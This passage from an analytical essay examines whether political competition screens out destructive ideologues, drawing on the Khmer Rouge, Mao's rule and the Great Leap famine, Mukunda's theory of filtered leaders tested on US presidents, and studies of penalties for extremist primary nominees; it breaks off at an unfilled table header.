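The comparison suggests that allies and circumstances matter more than fanaticism, but the two countries differed in too many ways to tell from these cases which difference was decisive.

Balcells and Kalyvas compared civil wars between 1944 and 2016 by whether the main rebel group was revolutionary socialist, meaning it professed some form of Marxism when the war began. They expected revolutionary socialist rebels to win more often, because these rebels were better organised and fought longer wars, but the outcomes were almost identical to those of other civil wars.

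| Outcome | Revolutionary socialist rebels | Other rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels won | 10 (25%) | 28 (24%) |
| Draw | 10 (25%) | 29 (25%) |
| Government won | 20 (50%) | 60 (51%) |

The pass ratio for movements that got as far as a civil war is therefore about 1.04 (25.0/23.9). Because there were only ten socialist victories, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2. All Souls College's *Revolutionary Rebels and the "Marxist Paradox"* summarises an earlier version of the research, which found that socialist rebels lost more often than others. The result therefore seems to depend on details of the data or method.

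Balcells and Kalyvas suspect that two effects cancelled out. Discipline and indoctrination made these rebels stronger. In Yugoslavia and Greece during the Second World War, and later in Eritrea, they outdid rival rebel groups that were less revolutionary. But the rebels also frightened governments and wealthy elites into fighting back harder, as in Peru. If this is right, fear of a radical doctrine does work as a filter, but only when the movement's enemies recognise the threat and act on it. The Khmer Rouge hid their doctrine behind Sihanouk, and their enemy was a corrupt government whose main ally was trying to leave the region.

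The table still leaves out most of the failures. Balcells and Kalyvas note that most revolutionary socialist groups that took up arms never grew strong enough to sustain a major insurgency. The overall pass ratio would be about 0.5 (0.5 × 1.04) if revolutionary socialist groups were half as likely as other armed groups to reach civil war, and about 2 if they were twice as likely. Estimating the ratio properly would require a list of all the movements that tried, including those that left hardly any records because the police broke them up after a few meetings.

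A Marxist movement is also not necessarily fanatical. The socialist category includes groups with very different attitudes to civilians, so these figures are better evidence about radical programmes than about destructive ideologues. Because they compare movements rather than individuals, they also cannot show whether a movement's most fanatical members become its leaders.

### Ruining their own side

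After they won, the Khmer Rouge made at least three decisions that badly damaged their own state. The first was to empty the cities. On the day they captured Phnom Penh, soldiers began driving its whole population, including hospital patients, into the countryside. This helped the leaders by scattering possible opponents, but it also turned doctors, engineers and mechanics into untrained farm workers in a country that badly needed their skills.

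The leaders also killed their own officials. Guards at S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh, tortured many party members and soldiers into naming supposed accomplices, who were next in line for arrest. *Khmer Rouge Victim Numbers, Estimating* gives a range of 15,000 to more than 20,000 deaths there. In 1978 the leadership purged the Eastern Zone, which So Phim governed, and killed much of its administration and army. So Phim killed himself that June. Of the eight men whom the 1963 congress had put on the party's top committee or added to its central committee, three died in the 1978 purges, including So Phim.

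These purges followed the lesson Pol Pot had learned from Stalin's book in Paris more than 20 years earlier. His long struggle for power had not weakened that belief and may have strengthened it, because spies and informers had threatened the party when it was small, and Samouth's death was a good reason to be suspicious. The same suspicion was disastrous in a government that needed competent officials to report bad news.

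The third decision was to attack Vietnam, which had several times Cambodia's population and an experienced army. From 1977 Khmer Rouge troops raided Vietnamese border villages and killed civilians. Short notes that Sihanouk and Lon Nol had also dreaded Vietnamese domination, so the hostility was not limited to communists. But such fear usually deters a country from provoking a stronger neighbour. Winning the civil war had led the Khmer Rouge leaders to overestimate their own strength. Short describes them telling themselves that their peasant soldiers had defeated the strongest military power on earth without help.

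This fits poorly with Waltz's view that rulers become cautious when punishment could remove them from power. It also counts against the idea that competition for power at least filters out people who would ruin their own side.

### How many people died

Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, estimates that the regime caused 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 per cent of the people who lived under it. His 95 per cent interval runs from 1.2 million to 2.8 million.

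The range is wide because Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998. Heuveline estimated the population when the Khmer Rouge took over by working forward from the 1962 census, and the population when they fell by working backward from the 1998 census. He then compared the loss with what normal mortality would have produced. The calculation depends on 47 uncertain quantities, such as birth rates and migration, so he ran it 10,000 times with different plausible values.

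Other methods give similar figures. Kiernan reached 1.671 million from about 500 interviews with families. Ewa Tabeau, a demographer for the tribunal that tried surviving Khmer Rouge leaders, compared 12 sources and put the most likely range at 1.747 million to 2.2 million, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Expert Has New Numbers on Deaths Under KR*.

Heuveline attributes about 1.1 million of the deaths to violence, with a range of 0.7 million to 1.5 million. That is about 12 per cent of the population, whereas 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, writes that the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter. Most of the other victims died of hunger, disease or exhaustion. The regime had cut food production and destroyed most medical care, so it was responsible for many of these deaths even where it did not intend them.

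### Removal by a foreign army

Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978 and captured Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. The purges had made this easier by driving officers from the Eastern Zone into Vietnam. Vietnam made one of them, Heng Samrin, head of state in the government it installed.

No one inside the regime managed to remove Pol Pot, although his colleagues had strong reasons to try. Selectorate theory suggests that supporters would abandon a leader who was killing them. But the party's secrecy made it dangerous to find out who else was unhappy, and anyone with his own troops, like So Phim, became a target.

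It is also unclear whether removing Pol Pot alone would have been enough. Judges at the tribunal found that he had ultimate decision-making power, as ECCC's *Pol Pot* reports, but also that he and other leaders shared a plan for a rapid "great leap forward", a phrase borrowed from Mao. The historian David Chandler told the same court that a "collective leadership" made policy, according to Cambodia Tribunal Monitor (2012). If Chandler is right, a palace coup might have replaced Pol Pot with someone who held much the same beliefs.

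Pol Pot's own side eventually turned on him, but only after he had been out of government for 18 years. The Khmer Rouge had retreated to the Thai border and fought on as guerrillas. In June 1997 Pol Pot had Son Sen, one of his oldest colleagues, killed, and other commanders then rebelled. Later that month Chandler (1997), in *A small, muddled, erratic, frightened man*, wrote that it was clear to most observers that Pol Pot no longer led the movement.

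In Cambodia, competition for power did not filter out destructive ideologues, either as people joined the movement or as they fought to lead it. People who disliked dogma left the Paris circle, and the later struggles favoured those who were secretive and had useful allies, whatever they planned to do with power. The regime fell only because it had provoked a stronger neighbour, and by then most of its victims were already dead. As 80,000 Hours points out, a totalitarian government that ruled the whole world would have no neighbours to overthrow it.

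## Why did competition inside Mao's party not stop him?

Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party to victory in a civil war in 1949 and ruled China for 27 years, until he died in September 1976. He ruled much longer than Pol Pot, who lost power to a foreign army in less than four years. Mao stayed in power despite the famine that his Great Leap Forward caused and his later attack on the party itself. The people around him were skilled politicians with good reasons to restrain him.

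The party's failure to remove Mao is evidence about the removal stage. It doesn't show what kind of official rose under him, which concerns the contest stage. A party can fail to remove a dangerous leader and still promote sensible people beneath him, who take over when he dies.

### Lushan, 1959

The Great Leap Forward began in 1958. The party moved peasants into huge communes with shared canteens and had many of them smelt steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The state based its demands for grain on those reports, so exaggerating the harvest left villagers with less to eat.

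By July 1959, Mao had accepted that some of this had gone too far, and a leadership meeting at Lushan was supposed to correct it. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, who had commanded China's troops in the Korean War, wrote Mao a private letter. It praised the Leap's achievements but blamed "petty-bourgeois fanaticism" for its mistakes. Mao had the letter circulated. A week later he told the meeting that if the army sided with Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another army.

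Only a few people supported Peng, and they lost power with him. The Central Committee, the large body that formally elects the party's top leaders, condemned them as an anti-party clique. Mao made Lin Biao, a loyal marshal, defence minister. A campaign against "right deviation" then punished more than 3 million party members, and officials revived the policies they had begun to relax.

Peng had evidence of failure, had a famous war record and headed the army. He asked only for a change of policy, not for Mao's removal. But Mao turned an argument about grain into a test of loyalty, forcing everyone present to choose between the two men. Most of them had also promoted the Leap in 1958, so agreeing with Peng would have meant admitting their own part in its failure.

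### The retreat of 1962 and Mao's return

The famine eventually forced a retreat. From late 1960 the party gave peasants back small private plots and shrank the units they farmed in, and in 1961 it began importing grain. In January 1962 about 7,000 officials gathered in Beijing to discuss what had gone wrong. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state and Mao's expected successor, told them that peasants in Hunan province blamed the disaster three parts on nature and seven parts on people. Mao criticised himself, but Lin Biao defended him and argued that the trouble came from not following Mao closely enough.

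Mao's colleagues had their best chance to stop him after the Great Leap Forward, when its failure was obvious and he had admitted some responsibility for it. But they only took over more of the daily management of the economy. Mao remained chairman of the party and of the commission that commanded the army, and by the autumn of 1962 he was attacking household farming and calling for renewed class struggle.

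In May 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies of socialism inside the party. That August he wrote a wall poster urging people to "bombard the headquarters". Student Red Guards beat teachers and officials, rival factions fought in the cities, and from 1967 the army took over much of the government. Liu died in detention in 1969. Deng Xiaoping, who had run the party's administration, went to work in a tractor factory. Red Guards seized Peng, who had long been out of office, and he died in custody in 1974.

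Mao's partial retreat therefore left him able to destroy the people who had managed it. By 1966 it was clear that the party had not corrected its leader, although an observer in 1962 might have concluded that it had.

### How prestige and the army beat a record of failure

In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, the political scientist Joseph Torigian (2022) used four power struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao to compare two accounts of how such struggles work. The first, which draws on selectorate theory, treats politics as an exchange. The second treats it as a fight over authority in which the rules are vague and nobody neutral enforces them.

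| Question | Politics as exchange | Politics as authority |
|---|---|---|
| Why do people back a contender? | He offers better rewards or more popular policies | He has more prestige and better personal ties, or damaging information about his rivals |
| Who makes the decision? | A known group with a say in who leads | Whichever body the winner manages to put in charge |
| What do soldiers and secret police do? | Enforce the decision | Choose which decision to obey |

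Torigian found that the authority account fitted all four cases better. In 1957, for example, most of the Soviet party's top committee wanted to remove Nikita Khrushchev. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, refused to accept his removal and used military planes to bring members of the much larger Central Committee to Moscow, where Khrushchev won. One of Khrushchev's opponents had remarked that, with officers now involved, tanks might come the next day.

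All four struggles took place after a dictator had died, so applying the theory to Mao's own survival extends it, but it fits well. Mao had led the revolution, and no colleague matched his prestige. He decided what the Lushan meeting was about, and afterwards he had a defence minister who owed him the job. Peng's better judgement about the harvest did little to offset these advantages.

Officials who hated what Mao was doing still obeyed him. Torigian quotes a general, Xu Shiyou, who told Mao in 1969 that the old officials resented the young rebels of the Cultural Revolution and stayed quiet only out of obedience to Mao. Communist parties also taught members that the party embodied the direction of history, so a leader who lost an argument would usually accept defeat, even disgrace, rather than split the party.

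A colleague who did want to act also risked being reported by the people he tried to recruit. Suppose he needed five others, and each person he approached had a 10 per cent chance of reporting him. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and discovery could mean prison or death. The same danger protected Pol Pot. Lin Biao's son did plan a coup against Mao in 1971, but it failed, and Lin Biao died while fleeing the country.

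Mao may also have faced less opposition than people suppose. The Chinese party's own history describes a long "two-line struggle" between his radical policies and the moderate ones of men like Liu. Torigian doubts this story in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), and suggests that people believe it because it is the one "the Chinese tell". If he is right, Mao's colleagues failed to stop him partly because they agreed with much of what he did. When the competitors are all committed revolutionaries, there may be no moderate group that could win.

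Victor Shih (2023), in a review also titled *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, accepts that prestige and armed force decided these struggles, but thinks Torigian goes too far in dismissing institutions, because the party's hierarchy still determined who could compete. No ambitious county chief ever challenged the leaders in Beijing, and generals who commanded hundreds of thousands of men did not try to rule. On this view, a strong filter at entry let only senior veterans of the revolution compete. These contenders were experienced, but their experience did little to guard against revolutionary doctrine.

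This kind of prestige also weakens the argument that dogmatists bring about their own defeat. Mao's early mistakes put his career and his life at risk, but by 1959 he had won the war, and the peasants suffered for his mistakes instead.

### How many died, and did Mao know?

Estimates of deaths in the Leap run from 15 million to 55 million, according to Wikipedia's *Great Leap Forward*. China had about 650 million people at the time, so these estimates amount to between 2 and 8 per cent of the population. That is a far smaller share than Cambodia lost under Pol Pot, but many more people. Most estimates for the Cultural Revolution fall between about 500,000 and 2 million deaths, though a few are much higher.

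Estimates of the famine's death toll differ because many deaths went unrecorded and demographers disagree about how many people would have died anyway. The toll is also disputed for political reasons. The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014) describes a series of articles that party journals published early in Xi Jinping's rule, questioning whether a massive famine had happened.

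Nearly all of these people died in the famine, so it matters whether fanaticism caused it. A common view is that the cause was ignorance, and that Mao wanted to make China rich, believed the harvest reports, and did not intend anyone to starve. James Kung, an economist who has studied the famine, calls the policies behind it "well-intended". If Mao would have stopped once he knew the facts, the famine was a terrible mistake and does not make him a destructive ideologue.

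China's official death rates, which probably understate the toll, imply about 15 million more deaths than if the death rate had stayed at its 1957 level.

| Year | Deaths per 1,000 people | Increase over 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 10.8 | – |
| 1958 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| 1959 | 14.6 | 3.8 |
| 1960 | 25.4 | 14.6 |
| 1961 | 14.2 | 3.4 |

Nearly four fifths of the increase in deaths came in 1960 and 1961, after Peng had told Mao that the Leap was going badly. Some of those people would have died even if Mao had listened, because the communes and the steel drive had already damaged farming. But the state collected the 1959 autumn harvest after Lushan, during a campaign against officials who said there was too little grain.

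Ignorance therefore explains the start of the famine much better than its length. Mao was also partly responsible for the bad information. In 1957 the party persecuted hundreds of thousands of people as "rightists", many of them for criticism it had invited, and in 1959 it punished millions more, so officials who knew their districts were starving had good reason to report good harvests.

Mao did not seek the peasants' deaths, and he gave way on several policies from late 1960, so he was not beyond all persuasion. The most reasonable reading is that he protected his doctrine and his authority despite serious warnings of the harm to other people. That is enough to make him a destructive ideologue if the term is defined by conduct. The case is simpler for the Cultural Revolution, which he started deliberately and whose violence he encouraged. Someone who rejects this reading of the famine would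 still attribute hundreds of thousands of deaths to Mao's doctrine, but not tens of millions.

### Ambition in the provinces

Some provinces took far more grain from their peasants than others did, and far more people died in them. The usual explanation was that some provincial leaders were truer believers. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, proposed that they were more ambitious. (The nomenklatura was the list of posts that the party controlled, and by extension the people who held them.)

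The argument depends on the party's top ranks. The Politburo, with about 20 members, stood above the Central Committee, which had full members, who could vote, and alternate members, who could not. Promotion from alternate to full member brought much more power, status and privilege. Full members then had almost no chance of reaching the Politburo, because its seats went to people who had played an important part in the revolutionary wars.

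An alternate member who ran a province therefore had much more to gain by pleasing Mao than a full member did. Mao had made it clear that he would reward radicalism, and a provincial leader could show it most convincingly by delivering a large amount of grain.

Kung and Chen measured radicalism by excess procurement, meaning grain taken beyond what a province could spare. They reported three main results:

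- The excess procurement ratio was about 3 per cent higher in provinces under alternate members than in provinces under full members.
- The excess death rate was higher by about 1.11 per thousand. In a province of 30 million people, that would be about 33,000 more deaths a year.
- Political rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

They concluded that career incentives, rather than ideology or personality, explained the pattern. Abandoned Footnotes' *Careerists and Ideologues in China's Great Leap Famine* (2011), a blog post on the study, quotes their remark that officials who could rise no further mostly "became satisfied careerists rather than revolutionary zealots".

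If this is right, a contest held under an ideologue can fill a government with people who act like ideologues but believe very little. Competition would then do little to prevent harm in the short run, since peasants starve whether an official takes their grain out of faith or ambition. The long-run prospects would be better, because careerists can drop a policy as soon as it stops helping their careers. Zeng Xisheng, the party secretary of Anhui, had pushed the Leap hard in a province with one of the worst death rates in China. In 1961 he let households farm their own fields and keep what they grew above a quota. He lost his post early in 1962, and the party soon ended the experiment.

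Even if the study's estimate is correct, other causes account for more than four fifths of the excess death rate. The study also compares provinces with each other, so it cannot measure the effect of orders that went to all of them. Mao set the national policy and decided what would earn promotion, so his beliefs could have caused most of the deaths even if no provincial leader shared them.

### What survives of the study

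The figures in Kung and Chen's study, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, are not reliable enough to use. In 2014 Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao challenged the study in the *Journal of Contemporary China*. They examined errors in it and considered political loyalty, alongside career incentives, as a source of radicalism. In 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. They warned that it may have misreported the models behind some estimates and wrongly compiled or calculated some indicators, which would make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis.

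The editors also referred readers to a second article by one of the original pair, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), which compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between alternate and full membership. These leaders should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference in how much grain they took is more likely to come from the rank itself. Kung found that the gap in grain taken near the line was three times the average gap between all alternate and all full members.

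This is a better design, and its result supports the original idea. But China had fewer than 30 provinces, so only a handful of their leaders could have been near the line, and a few unusual men could have produced the result. It would be much more convincing if an independent team confirmed it with open data.

Ambition is also hard to separate from fear. Alternate members had less protection than full members, and after 1959 any official could see what happened to people accused of right deviation. An alternate member might have taken too much grain to win a promotion or to stay out of prison. If he owed his career to Mao, he might also have followed him out of gratitude or conviction.

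Mao may have promoted officials who were already radical, as well as making others radical. Kung notes that shortly before the Leap, Mao promoted some lower-ranked but radical full members as exceptions, perhaps to motivate others who had stopped trying. In May 1958 the new members of the Politburo included Li Jingquan, the party leader in Sichuan, where millions of people later starved. Officials who saw this must have thought radicalism would help their careers. The history of these years supports that conclusion without the disputed statistics, but it does not support the stronger claim that belief mattered little.

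### Twenty-seven days

Mao died on 9 September 1976. Less than a month later, on 6 October, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had four leading radicals arrested: Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and her allies Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen. All four had risen to power during the Cultural Revolution. The party called them the Gang of Four and blamed them for the Cultural Revolution.

This is the best evidence from China for a filter. The four had made enemies of nearly every senior official and general who had suffered since 1966. When Mao could no longer protect them, they had almost no allies, as one would expect of people who treat potential partners as traitors. Hua also had a practical motive. He told officials from Shanghai the next day that the economy could wait no longer.

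But the details Torigian collected make it hard to call this a victory for moderate policies. Two of the four sat on the Politburo's standing committee, which then had only four members. Hua's group had more votes in the full Politburo but feared that the four would appeal to the Central Committee, as Khrushchev had done in 1957. Chen Yun, a party elder, counted the Central Committee's members and decided that a legal route might fail. Hua had Mao's bodyguard unit make the arrests without a full Politburo vote, while Ye Jianying, the senior marshal, kept the army ready.

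The radicals had known for months that they were militarily weak. That February, Yao had written in his diary that he had "no iron in my hand, just a pen". Their supporters in Shanghai considered an uprising, then gave up the idea because the city's militia could not fight the army.

Torigian also thinks the four were less extreme than their reputation suggests. They had made friendly approaches to some of the old officials, they accepted that economic development mattered, and they mainly tried to do whatever they thought Mao wanted. If so, they were closer to courtiers than to destructive ideologues, and their arrest is weak evidence that the party screened out fanatics.

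Shih points out that Beria, Stalin's police chief, had suddenly become open to liberalisation and a more flexible economy, but his colleagues killed him anyway. Both he and the radicals who fell in Beijing had colleagues who feared or hated them and controlled enough armed men to remove them. A contest like this removes people who frighten the other contenders, whatever they believe.

Mao's choice of successor also affected the result. According to Torigian, Mao would probably have preferred one of the four but concluded that none of them would last. If he had named one anyway, the struggle would probably have been longer and more destabilising.

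### From Hua to Deng

In the period that followed, Hua and Deng Xiaoping broadly agreed on the economy. Hua supported faster growth, foreign technology and the rehabilitation of many purged officials. He also preferred to make decisions collectively, whereas Deng did not like to share power. Torigian rejects the older account, in which Hua clung to Mao's ideas until the pragmatic Deng pushed him aside.

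Deng won because of his personal standing. He had helped command some of the largest campaigns of the civil war, and the generals respected him far more than the younger Hua. In August 1977, less than a month after he returned to office, a crowd at an army celebration stood and applauded wildly when his portrait appeared on stage. Early in 1979 he sent the army into Vietnam, although several senior colleagues had doubts. Whether or not he meant the war to strengthen his position at home, it showed them that the army obeyed him.

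Two sources told Torigian that in June 1980 Marshal Ye asked Hua whether they should deal with Deng as they had dealt with the Gang of Four. Hua refused, and in June 1981 he gave up the party chairmanship. Li Rui, a reformist party elder, later called Deng "half a Mao Zedong". So the contest favoured the more domineering of two men with similar policies.

It is therefore doubtful that competition selected Deng for his pragmatism. China would probably have changed direction under either man, because by then most of the serious contenders wanted it to. They agreed largely because they had lived through the famine and many had been victims of the Cultural Revolution. Lee (1990), in *From Revolutionary Cadres to Party Technocrats in Socialist China*, set out to learn which of its victims would return to office, and found that they had all returned and begun sweeping reforms.

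The blog Abandoned Footnotes tentatively suggests a different route from fanaticism to moderation. A dictator who demands proof of radicalism drives out people with principles and promotes careerists, who will say anything. When he dies, the careerists choose a successor who will protect their comforts, and the fervour fades. China fits this theory only in part. Hua had risen during the Cultural Revolution and then helped to end it, as the theory predicts. But the main reformers were people Mao had purged. *Dethroning the Mao-era Elite, Clearing the Way for Reform* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) shows that these reformers replaced Mao-era officials with younger ones, on a scale unprecedented in the People's Republic, rather than relying on new incentives to win them over. Evidently the reformers doubted that people promoted under Mao would adapt.

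The party did eventually correct course, and economic growth rose sharply afterwards. But the correction was slow and began only when Mao died of natural causes at 82. That was 17 years after Peng's letter, and the Cultural Revolution took up ten of those years. The party leadership made economic modernisation its priority in December 1978, 20 years after the Leap began. By 1983 most peasants were farming by household again, on much the same terms the party had abolished in Anhui in 1962.

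## Do elections and long careers screen out extremists?

Mao's colleagues had worked with him for decades before he ruled China, so a long career among people who know a candidate well does not guarantee that they will reject a destructive ideologue, though it might improve the odds. Democracies also hold elections, in which millions of strangers can reject the candidate. Most of the evidence on long careers and elections concerns the contest stage.

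### Mukunda's theory of filtered leaders

Large organisations usually spend years watching candidates for leadership and drop those who do not fit, until the few who remain are so alike that it hardly matters which of them wins. In *The paths of glory* (2011), Gautam Mukunda calls the winners filtered leaders. Unfiltered leaders have bypassed this process, so they may be very different from anyone else who could have had the job. If the limits on their power are weak, they can change a great deal.

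General Electric is one of his examples of a strict filter. He told Whitford and Elkind (2012), in *Do presidents need experience?*, that the company hired people at low levels and watched them for 20 to 25 years before considering them for chief executive. Heirs, outside hires and vice-presidents who take over when a president dies may skip most of this vetting. Company founders, including those of AI companies, also skip most of it.

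Mukunda told Koch (2012), in *The making of a stellar president*, that evaluation leads some people to change to fit the criteria and keeps out those who don't fit. Only the second effect clearly removes ideologues, because an ambitious ideologue might learn to sound like everyone else.

To judge whether a leader mattered, Mukunda asks what the likely alternative would have done. In 1860 the favourite for the Republican nomination was William Seward, a former governor and an experienced senator. Abraham Lincoln, who had almost no record in national politics, beat him. Southern states seceded, and their militia surrounded Fort Sumter, a federal outpost. According to NPR's *Decision Time* (2012), Seward thought the secession was a bluff and wanted to ignore it, while others wanted to declare war. Lincoln sent supplies, the Confederates fired first, and the attack united a divided North. Mukunda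 thinks there might have been no war under Seward.

His theory predicts that unfiltered leaders will vary more, with more triumphs and more disasters. He expects disasters to be more common than triumphs, because a decision that nobody else would make is usually bad. Destructive ideologues are unusual people, so a strict filter should stop most of them if the people doing the filtering also find them unusual.

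### The test on American presidents

Mukunda tested the prediction on 40 presidents. *Does experience really count for leaders?* (Whitford and Elkind, 2012) reports that he separated filtered from unfiltered presidents at eight years of national political experience in elective office. He counted 19 of the 40 as unfiltered, compared with at most three British prime ministers since 1832. He measured performance with a consensus of historians' rankings, which *Do great leaders need experience?* describes as covering the previous 60 years.

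| Place in the ranking | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 7 | 3 |
| Middle twenty | 4 | 16 |
| Bottom ten | 8 | 2 |

If filtering had nothing to do with performance, the chance that 15 or more of the 19 unfiltered presidents would rank in the top ten or the bottom ten would be about 1 in 1,600. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

The small number of cases also means that a few events can shape the whole result. Fillmore, Pierce, Lincoln, Andrew Johnson and Grant, five of the 15 unfiltered presidents at the extremes, all served between 1850 and 1877. Historians judge them largely by how they handled slavery, the Civil War and its aftermath. A crisis can also produce both an unfiltered president and an extreme reputation, because it makes voters more willing to try someone new and makes whoever wins look either heroic or hopeless.

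Classifying presidents as filtered or unfiltered also involves judgement. Andrew Johnson and John Tyler count as unfiltered, although each had spent well over eight years in Congress. This is presumably because they became president when their predecessors died, which Mukunda treats in *Extended Interview* as a way round the filter. Harry Truman also succeeded a president who had died, but Mukunda counts him as filtered because party leaders expected Franklin Roosevelt to die in office and chose Truman with that in mind. These decisions are defensible, but Mukunda made them knowing how each presidency had turned out. Whitford and Elkind's list of unfiltered presidents also includes James Polk, who had sat in the House of Representatives for 14 years.

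Rankings change too. Between Rottinghaus and Vaughn's 2015 and 2024 surveys, Grant rose nine places and Andrew Jackson fell 12 (*Official Results of the 2024 Presidential Greatness Project Expert Survey*, 2024). Some presidents' rankings in the 2024 survey varied with the respondents' politics. Republicans ranked Ronald Reagan 5th and Democrats ranked him 18th. C-SPAN, a television network, publishes a rival ranking that averages ten scores, and the order depends on how one combines them (Public Seminar, 2026).

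Five of Mukunda's 15 unfiltered presidents at the extremes (Wilson, Polk, Grant, George W. Bush and Coolidge) were outside the top and bottom ten in the 2024 survey. But Barack Obama came 7th and Donald Trump came last, and Mukunda considers both unfiltered, though neither was in the original test. Counting them, at least 12 of the 20 presidents at the extremes were unfiltered, so the pattern still holds but is weaker.

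Other researchers have tested whether experience improves a president's average performance. Balz (2010), in *Ready to Lead on Day One*, used seven expert surveys and found no evidence that it does. This is compatible with Mukunda's result because great successes and great failures can cancel out in an average. Sides (2011) describes a paper by Joseph Uscinski and Arthur Simon in which governors of large states and people with military service did better, while Washington outsiders did worse.

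None of these studies measured whether a president was an ideologue. In his later book *Picking Presidents*, Mukunda says that unfiltered presidents who fail often have dark traits or radical, simplistic ideologies. One of his main examples is Andrew Johnson, who tried to restore the South's pre-war social order and, in Mukunda's view, set back the rights of black Americans by a century. But a few examples aren't enough to calculate a pass ratio, and the test doesn't include losing candidates.

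James Buchanan, whom many historians consider the worst president, was among the most filtered presidents. To win the Democratic nomination in the 1850s, a candidate needed two thirds of the delegates, which gave Southern delegates a veto. They used it to reject anybody who opposed slavery. Buchanan had spent a long career giving the South what it wanted, and as president he did nothing effective to stop states from seceding. His career had filtered for loyalty to slavery, much as careers in Mao's party filtered for loyalty to the revolution. Long scrutiny removes people the selectors dislike, so it removes destructive ideologues only if the selectors object to their doctrine.

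### Chamberlain and Churchill

A filter that rejects unusual people will also reject some exceptionally good ones. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister from 1937 to 1940, had risen through the Conservative Party in the normal way. He made concessions to Hitler, hoping to avoid war, and Mukunda argues that the other plausible prime ministers would have done much the same. When Chamberlain's views differed from theirs, the government followed their views instead of his.

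Winston Churchill had warned about Hitler for years, but Conservative leaders thought he had poor judgement and kept him out of government until war began in September 1939. He became prime minister in May 1940 only because a failed campaign in Norway had brought Chamberlain down and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, did not want the job. Later that month Halifax wanted to explore possible peace terms through Italy, and Churchill opposed it. Under a more conventional leader, Britain might have made peace with Nazi Germany.

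Mukunda classes Churchill as unfiltered, but the label fits poorly. Churchill had first entered Parliament in 1900 and had held several of the highest offices, so he would easily pass the eight-year test. His colleagues had scrutinised him for 40 years and wrongly filtered him out, until a crisis overrode their decision.

Some of the signs that worried Conservatives about Churchill, such as intense conviction and indifference to what colleagues thought sensible, are also signs of a fanatic. A party that tries to keep out fanatics will therefore also keep out some people like him. Mukunda thinks a country should gamble on such a leader when it has little left to lose, as Britain did in 1940. Desperate people may reason the same way about a much worse candidate, so any filter that relies on caution may fail in a crisis.

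### Do voters punish extremists?

Colleagues judge candidates as they rise through a party, and the public judges them in a general election. In the United States, voters first choose each party's candidate in a primary election. Extreme nominees are hard to compare with moderate ones because they tend to run in different places, such as districts their party is sure to win or sure to lose.

Hall (2015) avoided this problem in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* by studying almost tied primaries for the House of Representatives between 1980 and 2010.

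1. He estimated each candidate's ideology from their donors. A candidate whose donors also gave to very conservative members of Congress counts as very conservative.
2. He took primaries in which the two leading candidates were far apart, and called the one further from the centre the extremist.
3. He compared districts where the extremist barely won the primary with districts where the extremist barely lost. If luck decides such close races, the two sets of districts should otherwise be alike.

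Nominating the extremist lowered the party's share of the general election vote by about 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points. The penalty was almost zero in safe districts. It was larger where local newspapers gave voters more information about their representatives.

*Seeing Like a District*, a reanalysis of Hall's study, objects that the design does not isolate the effect of ideology. Extremists may also be ruder, less experienced or worse at raising money, and any of these could lose them votes. The objection is important for advice to candidates but less so for whether elections filter out extremists, since extremists who lose because they are rude are still kept out of office.

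Money is one plausible reason. *Everything in Moderation* (Meisels 2025) studied the same kind of close primary and found that companies' political committees give less money to extremist nominees, as selectorate theory would predict.

### Has the penalty shrunk?

In 2018 Hall and Daniel Thompson published a similar study of elections from 2006 to 2014 and also found a large penalty for nominating extremists. They withdrew that finding in *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'* (2025). The party's presidential candidate had already done 6 to 12 points worse in districts that narrowly nominated extremists than in districts that narrowly rejected them, so much of the apparent penalty existed before the nomination. There are too few close primaries for luck to even out such differences.

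They then looked at about 900 primaries between 1980 and 2012, adjusted for the presidential vote, and found a penalty of 4 to 5 points. This lower figure suggests that the higher one is too large, but it does not simply replace it, because the sample differs from the one in Hall's original study. They also warn that close primaries cannot show whether the penalty is changing, because the method needs many years of data.

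Studies using other methods suggest that the electoral benefit of moderation has shrunk. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) reviews several. In state legislative elections, the effect of ideology in 2020 was half what it had been in 2000. In House elections between 2010 and 2016, the overall benefit of moderation was too small to distinguish from zero, although incumbents still gained from it, perhaps because voters know more about them than about challengers.

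Bonica, Rhee and Studen (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion*, compared votes for different offices on the same ballots between 2016 and 2022. Because the same people voted in each contest, differences in turnout could not affect the result. When the ideological midpoint between the two candidates moved by one standard deviation, the average penalty was only 0.6 points.

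Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) reaches a different conclusion from the sceptics. Its models of congressional elections from 2018 to 2024 show an advantage for moderates in every cycle. But the analysis covers only sitting members, for whom the older House data also show a lasting benefit from moderation, so both findings may be right.

Party loyalty is the most likely reason for the decline. Highton and Stone (2021), in *Reconciling Candidate Extremism and Spatial Voting*, propose that voters tolerate extremism in candidates of their own party. Good Authority describes a study that used surveys of more than 250,000 people. Respondents were more likely to turn out and vote for their party's candidate when they saw that candidate as more extreme.

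A rough model shows what these penalties would mean for the pass ratio. It assumes that a moderate nominee would get an average of 50 per cent of the vote in an even district and 65 per cent in a safe one, and that events outside the candidate's control typically move the result by 10 points either way. These three figures are invented. The 0.6-point penalty is also based on a somewhat different comparison from the other two penalties.

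| Penalty in points of the vote | Extremist's chance in an even district | Pass ratio, even district | Pass ratio, safe district |
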